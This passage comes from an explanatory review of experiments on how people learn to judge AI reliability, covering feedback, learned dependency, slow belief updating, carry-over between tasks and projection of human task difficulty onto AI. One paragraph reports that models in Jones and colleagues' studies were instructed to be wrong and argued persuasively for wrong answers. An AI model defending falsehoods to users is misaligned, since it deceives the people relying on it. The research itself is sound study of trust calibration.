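|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Whether it runs, within seconds | Security flaws and wrong results on unusual inputs |
| A recipe | How the dish turns out, the same day | Whether a different recipe would have been better |
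| A citation | Whether the source exists and supports the claim, if the user looks it up | Better sources that the tool left out |
| Medical advice | Whether the symptoms go away, after days or weeks | Whether they would have gone away anyway |
| A clause in a contract | Often nothing, unless there is a dispute | Whether the clause would hold up in court |

Code and recipes are largely self-checking because using them tests them, but the test is only partial. A programmer who sees a hundred scripts run without errors has learned that the tool writes code that runs, but not necessarily that the code is correct.

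Most colds clear up whatever a chatbot recommends, so a user who recovers may credit medical advice that did nothing. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on financial or career advice can take a long time, that the outcome of a job application depends on much besides the advice, and that some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

Many people who use AI for health questions don't see a professional afterwards. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 29% had used AI for information or advice about their physical health in the past year. Of these, 58% later saw a doctor or other health care provider. Among people who had used AI for mental health, 42% later saw a professional.

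In the same poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. Of this group, 69% trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not used them this way. It is unclear from the poll whether use creates trust or trusting people are more likely to use AI. Satisfaction is weak evidence that the answers were good, because participants in the experiments without feedback were satisfied enough to keep following a model that was always wrong.

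Still, lay people can check some medical advice. *But it sounded confident* (2026) tested them on AI-generated advice about symptoms. They often recognised inaccurate advice as incorrect, and inaccuracy lowered their trust more than anything else in the study. Some medical errors contradict what most adults know. The dangerous errors don't, and a user who catches the obvious ones may wrongly assume that there are no others.

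### Dependent users with the source in front of them

People may also have a way to check an answer but not use it well. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) gave participants hospital discharge instructions next to a version produced by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They randomly varied whether the AI version was accurate or contained altered medical details, and whether its key passages were in bold. Participants then rated their trust in the AI's information on a five-point scale. Before seeing the texts, those in the first experiment also answered questions about their habitual reliance on generative AI, which Ahmed and colleagues call learned dependency.

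The first experiment had 338 university students, nearly all studying business or economics, and each inaccurate text contained three altered details. The second had 563 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each inaccurate text contained six. In both experiments, participants trusted accurate versions more than inaccurate ones, and more dependent participants trusted the AI more overall but distinguished less between accurate and inaccurate versions. Bolding the key passages made no detectable difference, even though the bold type in the second experiment marked all six errors in the inaccurate version.

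The second experiment's regression gives a sense of the size of the effect. If *d* is how far a person's dependency score lies above the average, also on a five-point scale, the gap in trust between accurate and inaccurate texts is roughly

0.20 − 0.46 × *d*.

A person of average dependency trusted the accurate text only 0.20 points more. The gap was 0.43 points for someone half a point below average in dependency and about zero for someone half a point above.

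The first experiment's coefficients are 2.1 for accuracy and −0.40 for its interaction with dependency. The margin of error on the 2.1 is so wide that it is probably the gap for someone with a dependency score of zero, which is impossible on the 1-to-5 scale. If so, the gap would be about 0.9 points for someone who scored 3 and 0.1 for someone who scored 5. The students therefore seem to have noticed the errors more than the online workers did, even though there were half as many errors.

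Ahmed and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues but are weaker evidence about learning, because the experiments randomised the accuracy of the text, not people's past use of AI or the feedback they had received. Dependency might make people less critical, but uncritical people might become more dependent.

The questionnaires raise another doubt. Two of the four trust items in the second experiment concerned AI tools in general, and people who tend to agree with questionnaire statements would score high on both scales and show little sensitivity to accuracy. The regression implies that someone a full point above average trusted the inaccurate text more than the accurate one, which carelessness alone would not produce. The study does show that many people could not tell a good AI version from a bad one, even with the correct text on the same screen.

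### Students, short conversations and a model told to lie

Three of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues used undergraduates at one US university, with an average age of about 21. Experiment 4 had older participants from across the country, but all of them received feedback. The finding that people learn nothing about a chatbot's reliability without feedback therefore comes from students who had five conversations in a single session, averaging 1.2 minutes each in Experiment 1. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has many more chances to notice it contradicting itself or something they know.

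The participants also had no financial reason to be right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how much difference payment makes. They asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and gave some participants access to an AI that was almost always wrong. In one of their five experiments, without payment, 32% of answers from people without AI were "I don't know" or something similar, against 2% from people with it. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one lost ten cents, the figures rose to 41% and 8%. Payment also raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% for people who were paid the same but had no AI. These small payments did not make people cautious enough, though larger ones might do more.

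Feedback doesn't always solve the problem, either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes secretly faulty. In one experiment, people received both payment for each problem and feedback. They did better but still followed the faulty assistant.

The models in Jones and colleagues' experiments were wrong because they were instructed to be. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could have answered the questions correctly, but used their abilities to defend the wrong answer. A chatbot that is unintentionally wrong might express doubt or back down when a user pushes, which would make its errors easier to catch. But its errors could also be consistent with everything else it says.

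Feedback is also unusually informative when the model is always wrong. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, about two users in three will see no error in four conversations, even if they learn the correct answer after each one. Those users have no errors to learn from and may keep trusting the chatbot as much as they did at the start.

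## One assistant, three tasks, and the beliefs carried between them

The dot task and the chatbot conversations each used one kind of question, so participants never had to decide what a result on one task meant for another. People who use a general-purpose chatbot face that decision constantly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave 240 American adults one simulated assistant for three unrelated tasks and asked them after every answer how reliable they thought the assistant was.

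### An assistant that was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time

Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered general-knowledge questions about pictures. Each task had ten items, for 7,200 trials in all. A script made the assistant answer correctly on three of the ten grammar items, six of the travel items and nine of the picture items, with its errors in random positions. Biswas and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the six possible task orders.

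The percentages rank the three tasks in the same order as published test results, but Biswas and colleagues describe them as stylised, so they are not estimates of a current chatbot's success rates. The grammar figure is especially low. Each grammar question had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and participants had good reason to stop giving these questions to the assistant once they noticed how poorly it did.

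Before each task, participants rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next item right and how confident they were of doing the task themselves. For each item, they then chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer, without first seeing its answer. Afterwards they saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had not used it, and set the sliders again. The choice therefore tests whether people know which tasks to hand over, not whether they can spot a bad output.

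### How far ten results should move a belief

To judge whether people learned enough from each result, Biswas and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian learner, who revises a belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants under probability theory. Here the learner is estimating the assistant's success rate, and the standard model for this is the Beta-Binomial. Its Beta part describes how plausible the learner finds each possible success rate, and its binomial part gives the chance of any number of successes at a given rate.

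Combining the two reduces to counting. The learner's prior, the belief held before the new results, is worth α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, so the expected accuracy is α/(α + β). After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, the posterior, or revised belief, is

(α + *s*) / (α + β + *s* + *f*).

Suppose a user's prior is equivalent to 8 successes and 2 failures, an expected accuracy of 80%. The user then checks ten outputs, and five are right. The counts are now 13 successes and 7 failures, so the belief should fall to 65%. This is halfway between the prior's 80% and the observed 50% because each has the weight of ten trials. A user who updates at half the Bayesian rate lowers the belief by only half of those 15 points, to 72.5%.

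The benchmark depends on how firmly someone holds the prior, so Biswas and colleagues also asked participants what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The user in the example should reply 82% (9 out of 11) and 73% (8 out of 11). In this model, the gap between the two replies is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of trials the prior counts for. A gap of 9 points means the prior counts for ten trials, and a gap of 50 points means it counts for one.

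### Slower than they said they would be

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark. The estimated rate was 0.52, where 1 would match the benchmark. This estimate uses 3,430 belief changes from participants whose hypothetical replies passed strict checks. The checks were needed because some replies made no sense in the model, such as those in which a right answer would have lowered the person's belief. With looser checks, the rate was 0.47 across 5,670 changes, so the finding does not depend on who was excluded.

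Each person's benchmark was their own forecast of how much one result would change their belief, so the comparison depends on those forecasts being good. People who overestimate the change will appear to underreact to the actual results. The regression also subtracts each person's average change within a task, so it measures how their reactions varied from one result to the next, and only indirectly how much their beliefs had changed by the tenth item. The 72.5% in the example illustrates the rate and is not a measured belief.

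Laboratory studies of belief usually find this kind of under-reaction, which psychologists call conservatism. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that this is partly because those studies used strong evidence. They showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. People under-reacted to signals that should have moved them from 50% to well above 64%, and over-reacted to signals that should have moved them only slightly. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

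A single result from an AI tool can be weak or strong evidence of how reliable the tool is. Suppose a user thinks a tool is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 70% of the time. A correct answer should raise the probability that it is the better tool only to 56%, while an error should raise the probability that it is the worse one to 75%. If the pattern found by Augenblick and colleagues holds here, users will overreact to each success, underreact to each failure, and end up trusting the tool too much. This is an extrapolation, and the single average rate in the three-task experiment cannot confirm it or rule it out.

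People may not be learning in a Bayesian way at all, even slowly. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed the judgements of 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid and rated its reliability after every recommendation. They fitted the same Beta model and several rival models to each student's judgements. Among students for whom one model clearly won, the Beta model was the best for at most 9% in any condition. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, which makes it sensible to discount old results, but the Beta model did no better (4%) in the condition where reliability stayed the same.

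The model that did best overall keeps two running estimates. After each result, the slow one closes about 1% to 4% of the gap between expectation and outcome, and the fast one closes 11% to 44%. The learner normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. Someone who learns this way seems to hardly change their mind for long stretches, then to change it quickly after a surprise. A single average rate would hide both patterns. A person's belief at the end of a task can also depend heavily on how the last few items went.

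### Does a good first task raise hopes for the second?

Participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When their belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting belief in the next was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Biswas and colleagues had set zero carryover as the rational benchmark because the tasks were unrelated, and they conclude that people anchor on past impressions.

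Part of this link probably reflects stable differences between people rather than what happened in the first task. Some people expect AI to be good at everything, or tend to push sliders further to the right, so they give high numbers both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point questionnaire about trust in automation began their tasks with expectations about 8 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared participants only with themselves, which removes these stable differences, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer statistically significant.

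However, that comparison is biased in the opposite direction. It tests whether a person's starting belief rose from the second task to the third when their closing belief had risen from the first to the second. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high guess will tend to end it high as well, and has less room to start the third task even higher. With only two observations per person, this pulls the estimate down and could hide real carry-over.

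The random task order gives better evidence of spillover between tasks, because it determined which task people had just finished, whatever their personality. For each additional 10 points of accuracy in the previous task, the next starting belief was 0.9 points higher. Someone who came from the picture questions would start about 5 points above someone who came from grammar. Because the order was random, the experience of the previous task must have caused most of that difference.

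How much 5 points matters depends on how much people had learned in the first task. If those who did the picture questions finished only 15 points more optimistic than those who did grammar, they carried over about a third of the difference, but if the gap was 30 points, they carried over less than a fifth. The effect of the assistant's accuracy also can't be separated from the effect of the task, because grammar was always the task it did badly. Watching an AI answer questions about photographs might impress people in a way that ten correct grammar judgements would not.

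### How much carry-over is too much

Zero carryover between tasks is a strange benchmark when the assistant is the same throughout. Someone who knows nothing else about it can reasonably judge its general quality from its performance on one task. Participants seem to have had no idea where its strengths lay, so the previous task was their best information. Once their previous belief is taken into account, they started the picture task expecting slightly less of the assistant than they did on grammar, although it went on to do three times as well. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), which reports an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, states that a rational person ignores the second task only if it is uninformative about the first.

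A simple model shows what the right amount depends on. Suppose assistants differ in overall quality with variance *Q*, and each assistant's accuracy on a particular task departs from its overall level with variance *J*, for jaggedness. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, the share of a belief about one task that should carry over to another is

*Q* / (*Q* + *J*).

If overall quality typically varies by 10 points and accuracy between tasks by 15, the share is 100/(100 + 225), or 31%, so carrying over 3 points in 10 would be about right. An assistant that scores 30%, 60% and 90% varies by about 24 points between tasks, and the share falls to 14%. The more an assistant's accuracy varies between tasks, the less a user can learn about one task from another. A user who doesn't yet know how much it varies can carry over too much even if they reason correctly.

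To show that people carry beliefs from one task to another too much, a study would have to compare how much they do this with how strongly accuracy on different tasks is correlated across real AI tools. It could also check whether the carry-over weakens as tasks become less alike. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposed that it does, at least for household robots. The clearest sign of excess would be people still letting a tool's performance on one task affect their beliefs about another after they had seen its record on both.

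Erlei and colleagues came close to testing this. Their 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed and could delegate either prediction to an AI. One crop was easy because participants received a useful rule for it, and the other was hard. Everyone saw the AI's results on each crop for 20 simulated rounds, then did ten practice rounds with feedback. For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions on both crops. For others, it was just as good on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one.

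Those errors cut delegation of the easy crop from 46% to 35% in one version of the experiment and from 52% to 41% in another, although the AI's performance on that crop had not changed. After 30 rounds of direct evidence, its record on the other crop should have counted for very little. The drop is better evidence of irrational spillover than anything in the three-task experiment. It also meant that people under-used the AI, because delegating was the best choice for almost everyone.

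But errors on one task did not always lower reliance on the others. When the AI made errors on the easy crop instead, delegation of the hard crop fell from 78% to 73% in the first version, a difference that could be chance, and rose from 71% to 82% in the second. Erlei and colleagues had not expected the rise. Perhaps people assume that an AI that fails at tasks they can manage alone is specialized for the ones they find difficult.

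Evidence from a real language model is more limited. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs for Persuasive Co-Writing*, had 32 bilingual writers each write a charity advertisement in English and another in Spanish, with an assistant that performed better in English. For the English text, writers who began in English used the assistant's drafting feature 28 times, while those who began in Spanish used it 10 times. However, the writers who began in English also used it more for the Spanish text. With 16 people in each group, the simplest explanation may be that one group happened to include a few keener users. The advertisements also raised similar donations whichever language came first.

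Spillover can even occur between systems. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that people who had seen one algorithm perform badly were less willing to use other, unrelated ones. This spillover is harder to justify because unrelated algorithms are less likely to be similar in quality, though people might still reasonably conclude that algorithms in general are worse than they had thought.

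### From belief to delegation

People's beliefs about the assistant did affect what they delegated to it. In the regression that includes both beliefs and self-confidence, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate 55% of the time with the higher belief, or 46% with the higher self-confidence. The two effects are closer in size than Biswas and colleagues suggest when they call beliefs the dominant driver, and given the margins of error, the effects could be equal. The results also contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that self-confidence stopped mattering once beliefs were taken into account.

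The task mattered too, as Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance would suggest. When people stated the same belief about the assistant's accuracy, the odds of delegating a picture question were about three times those of delegating a grammar question. People may have enjoyed judging sentences, or found it quicker than looking something up. They may also have felt better at it, and this comparison does not adjust for self-confidence.

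### Where a newcomer starts

Together, carry-over and slow updating suggest that the order in which a newcomer tries tasks could affect how well they use a tool. Biswas and colleagues randomised the order but did not report whether any order led to more misplaced delegation, so what follows is inference.

Two hypothetical newcomers, Ana and Ben, expect the tool to be 60% accurate on any unfamiliar task, and they use it whenever they expect at least that. Ana starts with picture questions, where the tool is right 90% of the time, and her estimate rises to 80%. Ben starts with grammar, where it is right 30% of the time, and his falls to 40%. When they swap tasks, 30% of the change in each estimate carries over. Ana now expects 66% accuracy on grammar, so she uses the tool, although it will get most of the questions wrong. Ben expects 54% on the picture questions, so he does them himself, although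 the tool would get nearly all of them right.

Checking the results can correct Ana's over-reliance. If a Bayesian's prior is worth ten trials, two failures in a row would lower their estimate below 60%, while someone updating at half that rate would need three. If Ana can't tell good grammar from bad, she may keep over-relying on the assistant indefinitely.

Ben's under-use is harder to correct. In the experiment, he would have seen the assistant's answers to the picture questions even when he did them himself, and his belief would have risen. Outside the laboratory, a task unrelated to pictures would leave him in Gans's abstention trap, and only a trial he expects to go badly could show him his mistake.

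A strict cut-off at 60% probably overstates how much the order matters. Based on the regression on delegation, the 12-point difference between Ana's and Ben's starting beliefs would move someone from delegating half the time to about 56% of the time. Most people in Ben's position would still try the tool now and then, and learn from it. The order should matter most for people who try each new use only once, and for tasks that come up too rarely for a second try.

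## Judging an AI by tasks that are easy or hard for people

In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants carried a general impression of the assistant from one task to the next. People may also consider how hard a task looks when judging an AI. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, a user may lose more faith in it than if it gets a tax question wrong, because a person who couldn't count letters would probably know little about tax. In *Human Learning about AI*, the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "projection" for the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI.

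### Why a silly mistake seems to reveal more

Dreyfuss and Raux start from the way school tests measure people. In their model, a person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each question has a single level of difficulty. Even weak students usually solve easy questions, so failing one strongly suggests low ability. Solving a hard question strongly suggests high ability.

Suppose strong students get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while weak students get 50% and 10%. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees one answer.

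| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Hard question right | 83% |
| Easy question right | 64% |
| Hard question wrong | 36% |
| Easy question wrong | 17% |

The model then assumes that people judge an AI by a mixture of two difficulties:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI.

If λ is 1, a user treats the AI exactly as the teacher treats the student, and if λ is 0, the user knows what is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that people start from how hard a task is for humans and adjust that using whatever unreliable information they have about AI, so people with less information project more. They therefore don't insist on calling projection a bias, since someone who knows nothing about a tool needs some starting assumption. The harm depends on how much the tasks that are hard for AI differ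 from those that are hard for people.

### ChatGPT's school mathematics

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people poorly predicted how well an AI would do. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international series of school mathematics and science tests, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of online adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people. It got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty.

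They then asked 911 adults to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves and earned small bonuses for accurate estimates. Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right, but they wrongly expected it to do worse on harder problems. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, while the true figure was about 82% throughout.

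Estimates for people fell much more steeply, from about 85% to 30%. However, among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of other people's mathematics, estimates for people fell almost as slowly as those for ChatGPT. Participants may have pictured ChatGPT as an unusually good human mathematician.

In the next part, 809 participants saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem, learned whether it was right, and re-estimated its chance of solving a different, hard problem. A success on one of the hardest problems raised estimates about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one (both figures calculated from the regressions). When participants were judging people instead of ChatGPT, the gap between failures was about 11 points. So ChatGPT's silly mistakes had a real but modest effect. One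 explanation Dreyfuss and Raux offer is that people also reason directly from one problem to a similar one. A hard problem that ChatGPT fails resembles the hard problem they are about to predict, so the failure counts for more and the gap narrows.

### Sixty results and an all-or-nothing choice

In the model, the mistake can persist even in a longer trial that provides more evidence than a single answer. If a firm that projects fully tries an AI on hard tasks and sees it beat the staff, it concludes that the AI has more ability than the staff and gives it the easy tasks too. If the AI does worse than the staff, the firm concludes that it is worse at everything and drops it, so the firm sees no more results that could change its mind. Using the AI for only one kind of task is never a stable outcome, even when it is the best one.

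Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 participants and 60 problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. For each problem, participants chose either a random person or an AI to solve it, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

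Fifty-nine participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw it presented as a "black box", with no human references. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box presentation to reduce projection.

| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 | Chose it for Morgan | Chose it for the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
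| AI for hard problems only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| No AI, or AI for easy problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

Projection can't be the only reason people over-used the AI, because a participant who split the easy problems evenly between people and the AI would have seen the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time by luck. But luck would affect both groups alike, so the way the AI was presented probably made a difference. Participants who saw it presented as a black box also started with lower expectations, but the gap in over-use remained after adjusting for those expectations.

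The evidence that a plainer presentation leads to better choices is weaker. In an earlier round with 309 participants, Dreyfuss and Raux did not label the problems by school level. The black box again reduced over-use but did not increase the share of participants who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think participants misjudged which set was harder. That explanation is plausible but was not part of the original plan.

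Over-using the AI also lowered scores less than under-using it in this experiment. Using the AI for everything meant 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20, and not using it at all meant 4.3 fewer.

### Two useless answers about parenting

The clearest case of people turning away from a good tool is Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, the parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its answers are sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked.

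Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations in which two users asked the same question and got equally useless answers, but one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. For instance, when users asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey told one where in the car to install the seat and gave another advice about brands of baby food. Other parents had rated how useful the answers were and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way.

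The experiment included 905 people who had young children, were expecting one or were trying to have one. Everyone read the same three useful answers and then two useless ones, each drawn from a pair. One group saw the more reasonable answer from each pair, and the other saw the less reasonable one. The less reasonable answers reduced expectations of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more reasonable ones did, and trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the less reasonable answers chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones.

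Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% actually used Dewey. These percentages represent about six and 15 people, so the choice of link is much stronger evidence.

Users rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, so some of these parents probably gave up a helpful tool because its mistakes looked stupid. They couldn't have known that a strange error was no worse a sign than an ordinary one. The strange errors put people off most, but they may be among the least dangerous because they were easier to catch. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food will notice the mistake, but a sensible answer to a slightly different question could mislead them.

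### When a more capable model leads people further astray

People use AI for much more than mathematics and parenting. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize across 79 kinds of task, including law, literature, business and logic puzzles. They use the term "human generalization function" for the link between what a person has seen a model do and what that person expects it to do next.

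Survey participants estimated a language model's chance of answering a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not change it. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and included more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

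The final version of BERT predicted whether beliefs would change with an AUROC of 0.81 on pairs it had not seen, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. People's generalizations are therefore fairly regular. BERT also predicted more changes after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colour would affect expectations about a difficult chemistry question but a right answer would not, which is also how a user who projects would reason.

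People's generalizations about a model can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong, and a more capable model can make the consequences worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly use the first only for arithmetic but conclude that the second can do all mathematics, including single-variable calculus.

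With 100 questions of each kind, the first model would give this user 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second would give 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the second model's net benefit is worth 150 right answers, compared with 100 for the first. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the second model has no net benefit, and the first is better.

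To test for this in real models, Vafa and colleagues combined the answers of eight language models with BERT's predictions of people's beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but the worst (0.379) for users who would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure it was right. The researchers conclude that when mistakes do serious harm, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

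The measurements support a narrower claim. At the 99% level, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 in a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and nobody in the study made a high-stakes decision. Making fewer errors also doesn't in itself improve a model's score. The score is divided by each model's own weighted total, so at the 99% level it measures almost entirely how much people would doubt the model's wrong answers.

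The two extreme scores mean that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, and the weakest model's about 61%. If GPT-4 failed 20 questions in 100 and the weakest model failed 60, and people accepted wrong answers at those rates, they would accept about 12 errors from GPT-4 and 37 from the weakest model. The result suggests that people could not foresee GPT-4's failures any better than those of a much weaker model.

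In a side study on chemistry and logic questions, people judged other people's chances of answering correctly more accurately than a language model's. This fits with projection, since habits learned from judging people should work best on people. However, the side study used answers from only 15 people.

### Where newer models fail

GPT-4 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are long out of date, and their scores reveal little about current tools. What people find hard may now be a better guide to where AI fails, but newer tests suggest that this depends heavily on the kind of task.

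In mathematics, someone who used human difficulty to predict which problems an AI would get right would do better than chance, but not by a lot. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of candidates. Those error rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy when the models answered almost at once, and 18% when they reasoned at length.

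Models with nearly the same score could also fail on different problems, one on those that people found hard and the other on those that people found easy. Extra reasoning sometimes made a model fail on easy problems. One Qwen model got 11 of the 204 easier problems wrong after reasoning at length, although it usually solved them without doing so. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 99.4% of the problems, so it rarely failed on either easy or hard ones.

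For some visual tasks, how hard people find them is a much worse guide to how well an AI will do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 puzzles, such as counting tangled loops in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Later models may well do better. The six models tested also tended to solve different puzzles, so learning one model's weaknesses would be of limited help in predicting another's.

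Similar mismatches occur in language tasks. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed "data" and "papa", which people found easily, more than 92% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools studies on using AI to mark short school answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well models marked it. It warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

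### Bidding to use a tool that draws diagrams

If people project human difficulty onto AI, they should rely less on a tool that fails on easy tasks than on one that fails equally often on hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool for drawing diagrams. Each participant watched the tool attempt the same ten diagrams, which ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

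Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right one. The computer picked a random price for each diagram, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The bid therefore determined whether they bought, but not how much they paid. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success should value using it at $0.30. If they bid $0.40, they might have to pay $0.35, and if they bid $0.20, they might miss the chance to buy at $0.25. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, and use it because people do best by bidding what they think something is worth.

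More errors lowered the bids, but not by much.

| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies | Bid if people trusted the record but expected 60% of their own requests to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0.27 | 54% | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.24 | 48% | $0.21 |
| Five | $0.21 | 42% | $0.15 |

The last two columns are calculations that assume people neither seek nor avoid risk. Participants had to write their own requests, so they had good reason to expect less success than they had just seen. Even so, their bids fell only half as far as the calculated bids in the last column. Biswas and colleagues found a similarly slow response to an assistant's results.

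Whether the AI made its errors on easy or hard diagrams mattered less. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a clear effect, but concluded that people in this setting were not averse to jaggedness.

Two other results suggest an effect. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be before and after the experiment, and easy errors lowered these ratings more than hard ones. That result is barely significant, and only in a one-sided test. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis, and its margins of error are surprisingly small for so few people, perhaps because the analysis treated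 each person's bids as independent.

To explain the main result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity. A tool's strengths and weaknesses are aligned if they match what the user expected, and clear if the user is confident about what they are. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, but they are clear because everyone knows what it can do. In the experiment, failures on easy diagrams were poorly aligned with expectations but just as clear as failures on hard ones, because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which grouped the failures at one end, and participants then saw a summary of the results. The researchers expect that a pattern that is hard to see would reduce reliance more than one that is only unlike a person's, but they have not yet tested this.

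### Why the two sets of results may not conflict

The results are closer than the conclusions suggest. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. On a $0.50 reward, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues estimated a difference of about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent, so their experiment cannot rule out a 2.5-cent effect, which would be about as large as the effect of seeing two more errors.

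The study's design may also have masked projection. Everyone watched the same ten diagrams, so a tool that failed on the simple ones must have succeeded on the complex ones, and participants saw embarrassing failures together with impressive successes. In the earlier example, a student who gets only one of the two questions right has a 50% chance of being strong, whether it is the easy one or the hard one.

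This happens because the student's success rates follow the simplest logistic model of testing, in which only the number of right answers matters once everyone has faced the same questions. Participants who projected completely could therefore have made the same average bid in both conditions. Comparing bids on simple diagrams with bids on complex ones would be a better test. After watching the tool fail on simple diagrams, someone who still projected would bid more for a simple diagram than for a complex one, while someone who had learned the pattern would bid more for the complex one.

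Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments in which silly errors did damage lacked this balance. In one, participants saw a single answer, and in the other, everyone saw the same three good answers. How clear the pattern of failures is may also matter. ChatGPT's failures in mathematics followed no visible pattern, and neither did Dewey's failures, so people had little to judge by except what a person would find easy. The diagram tool's failures could be summarised in a sentence. People probably project human difficulty onto an AI most when they can't see any other pattern.

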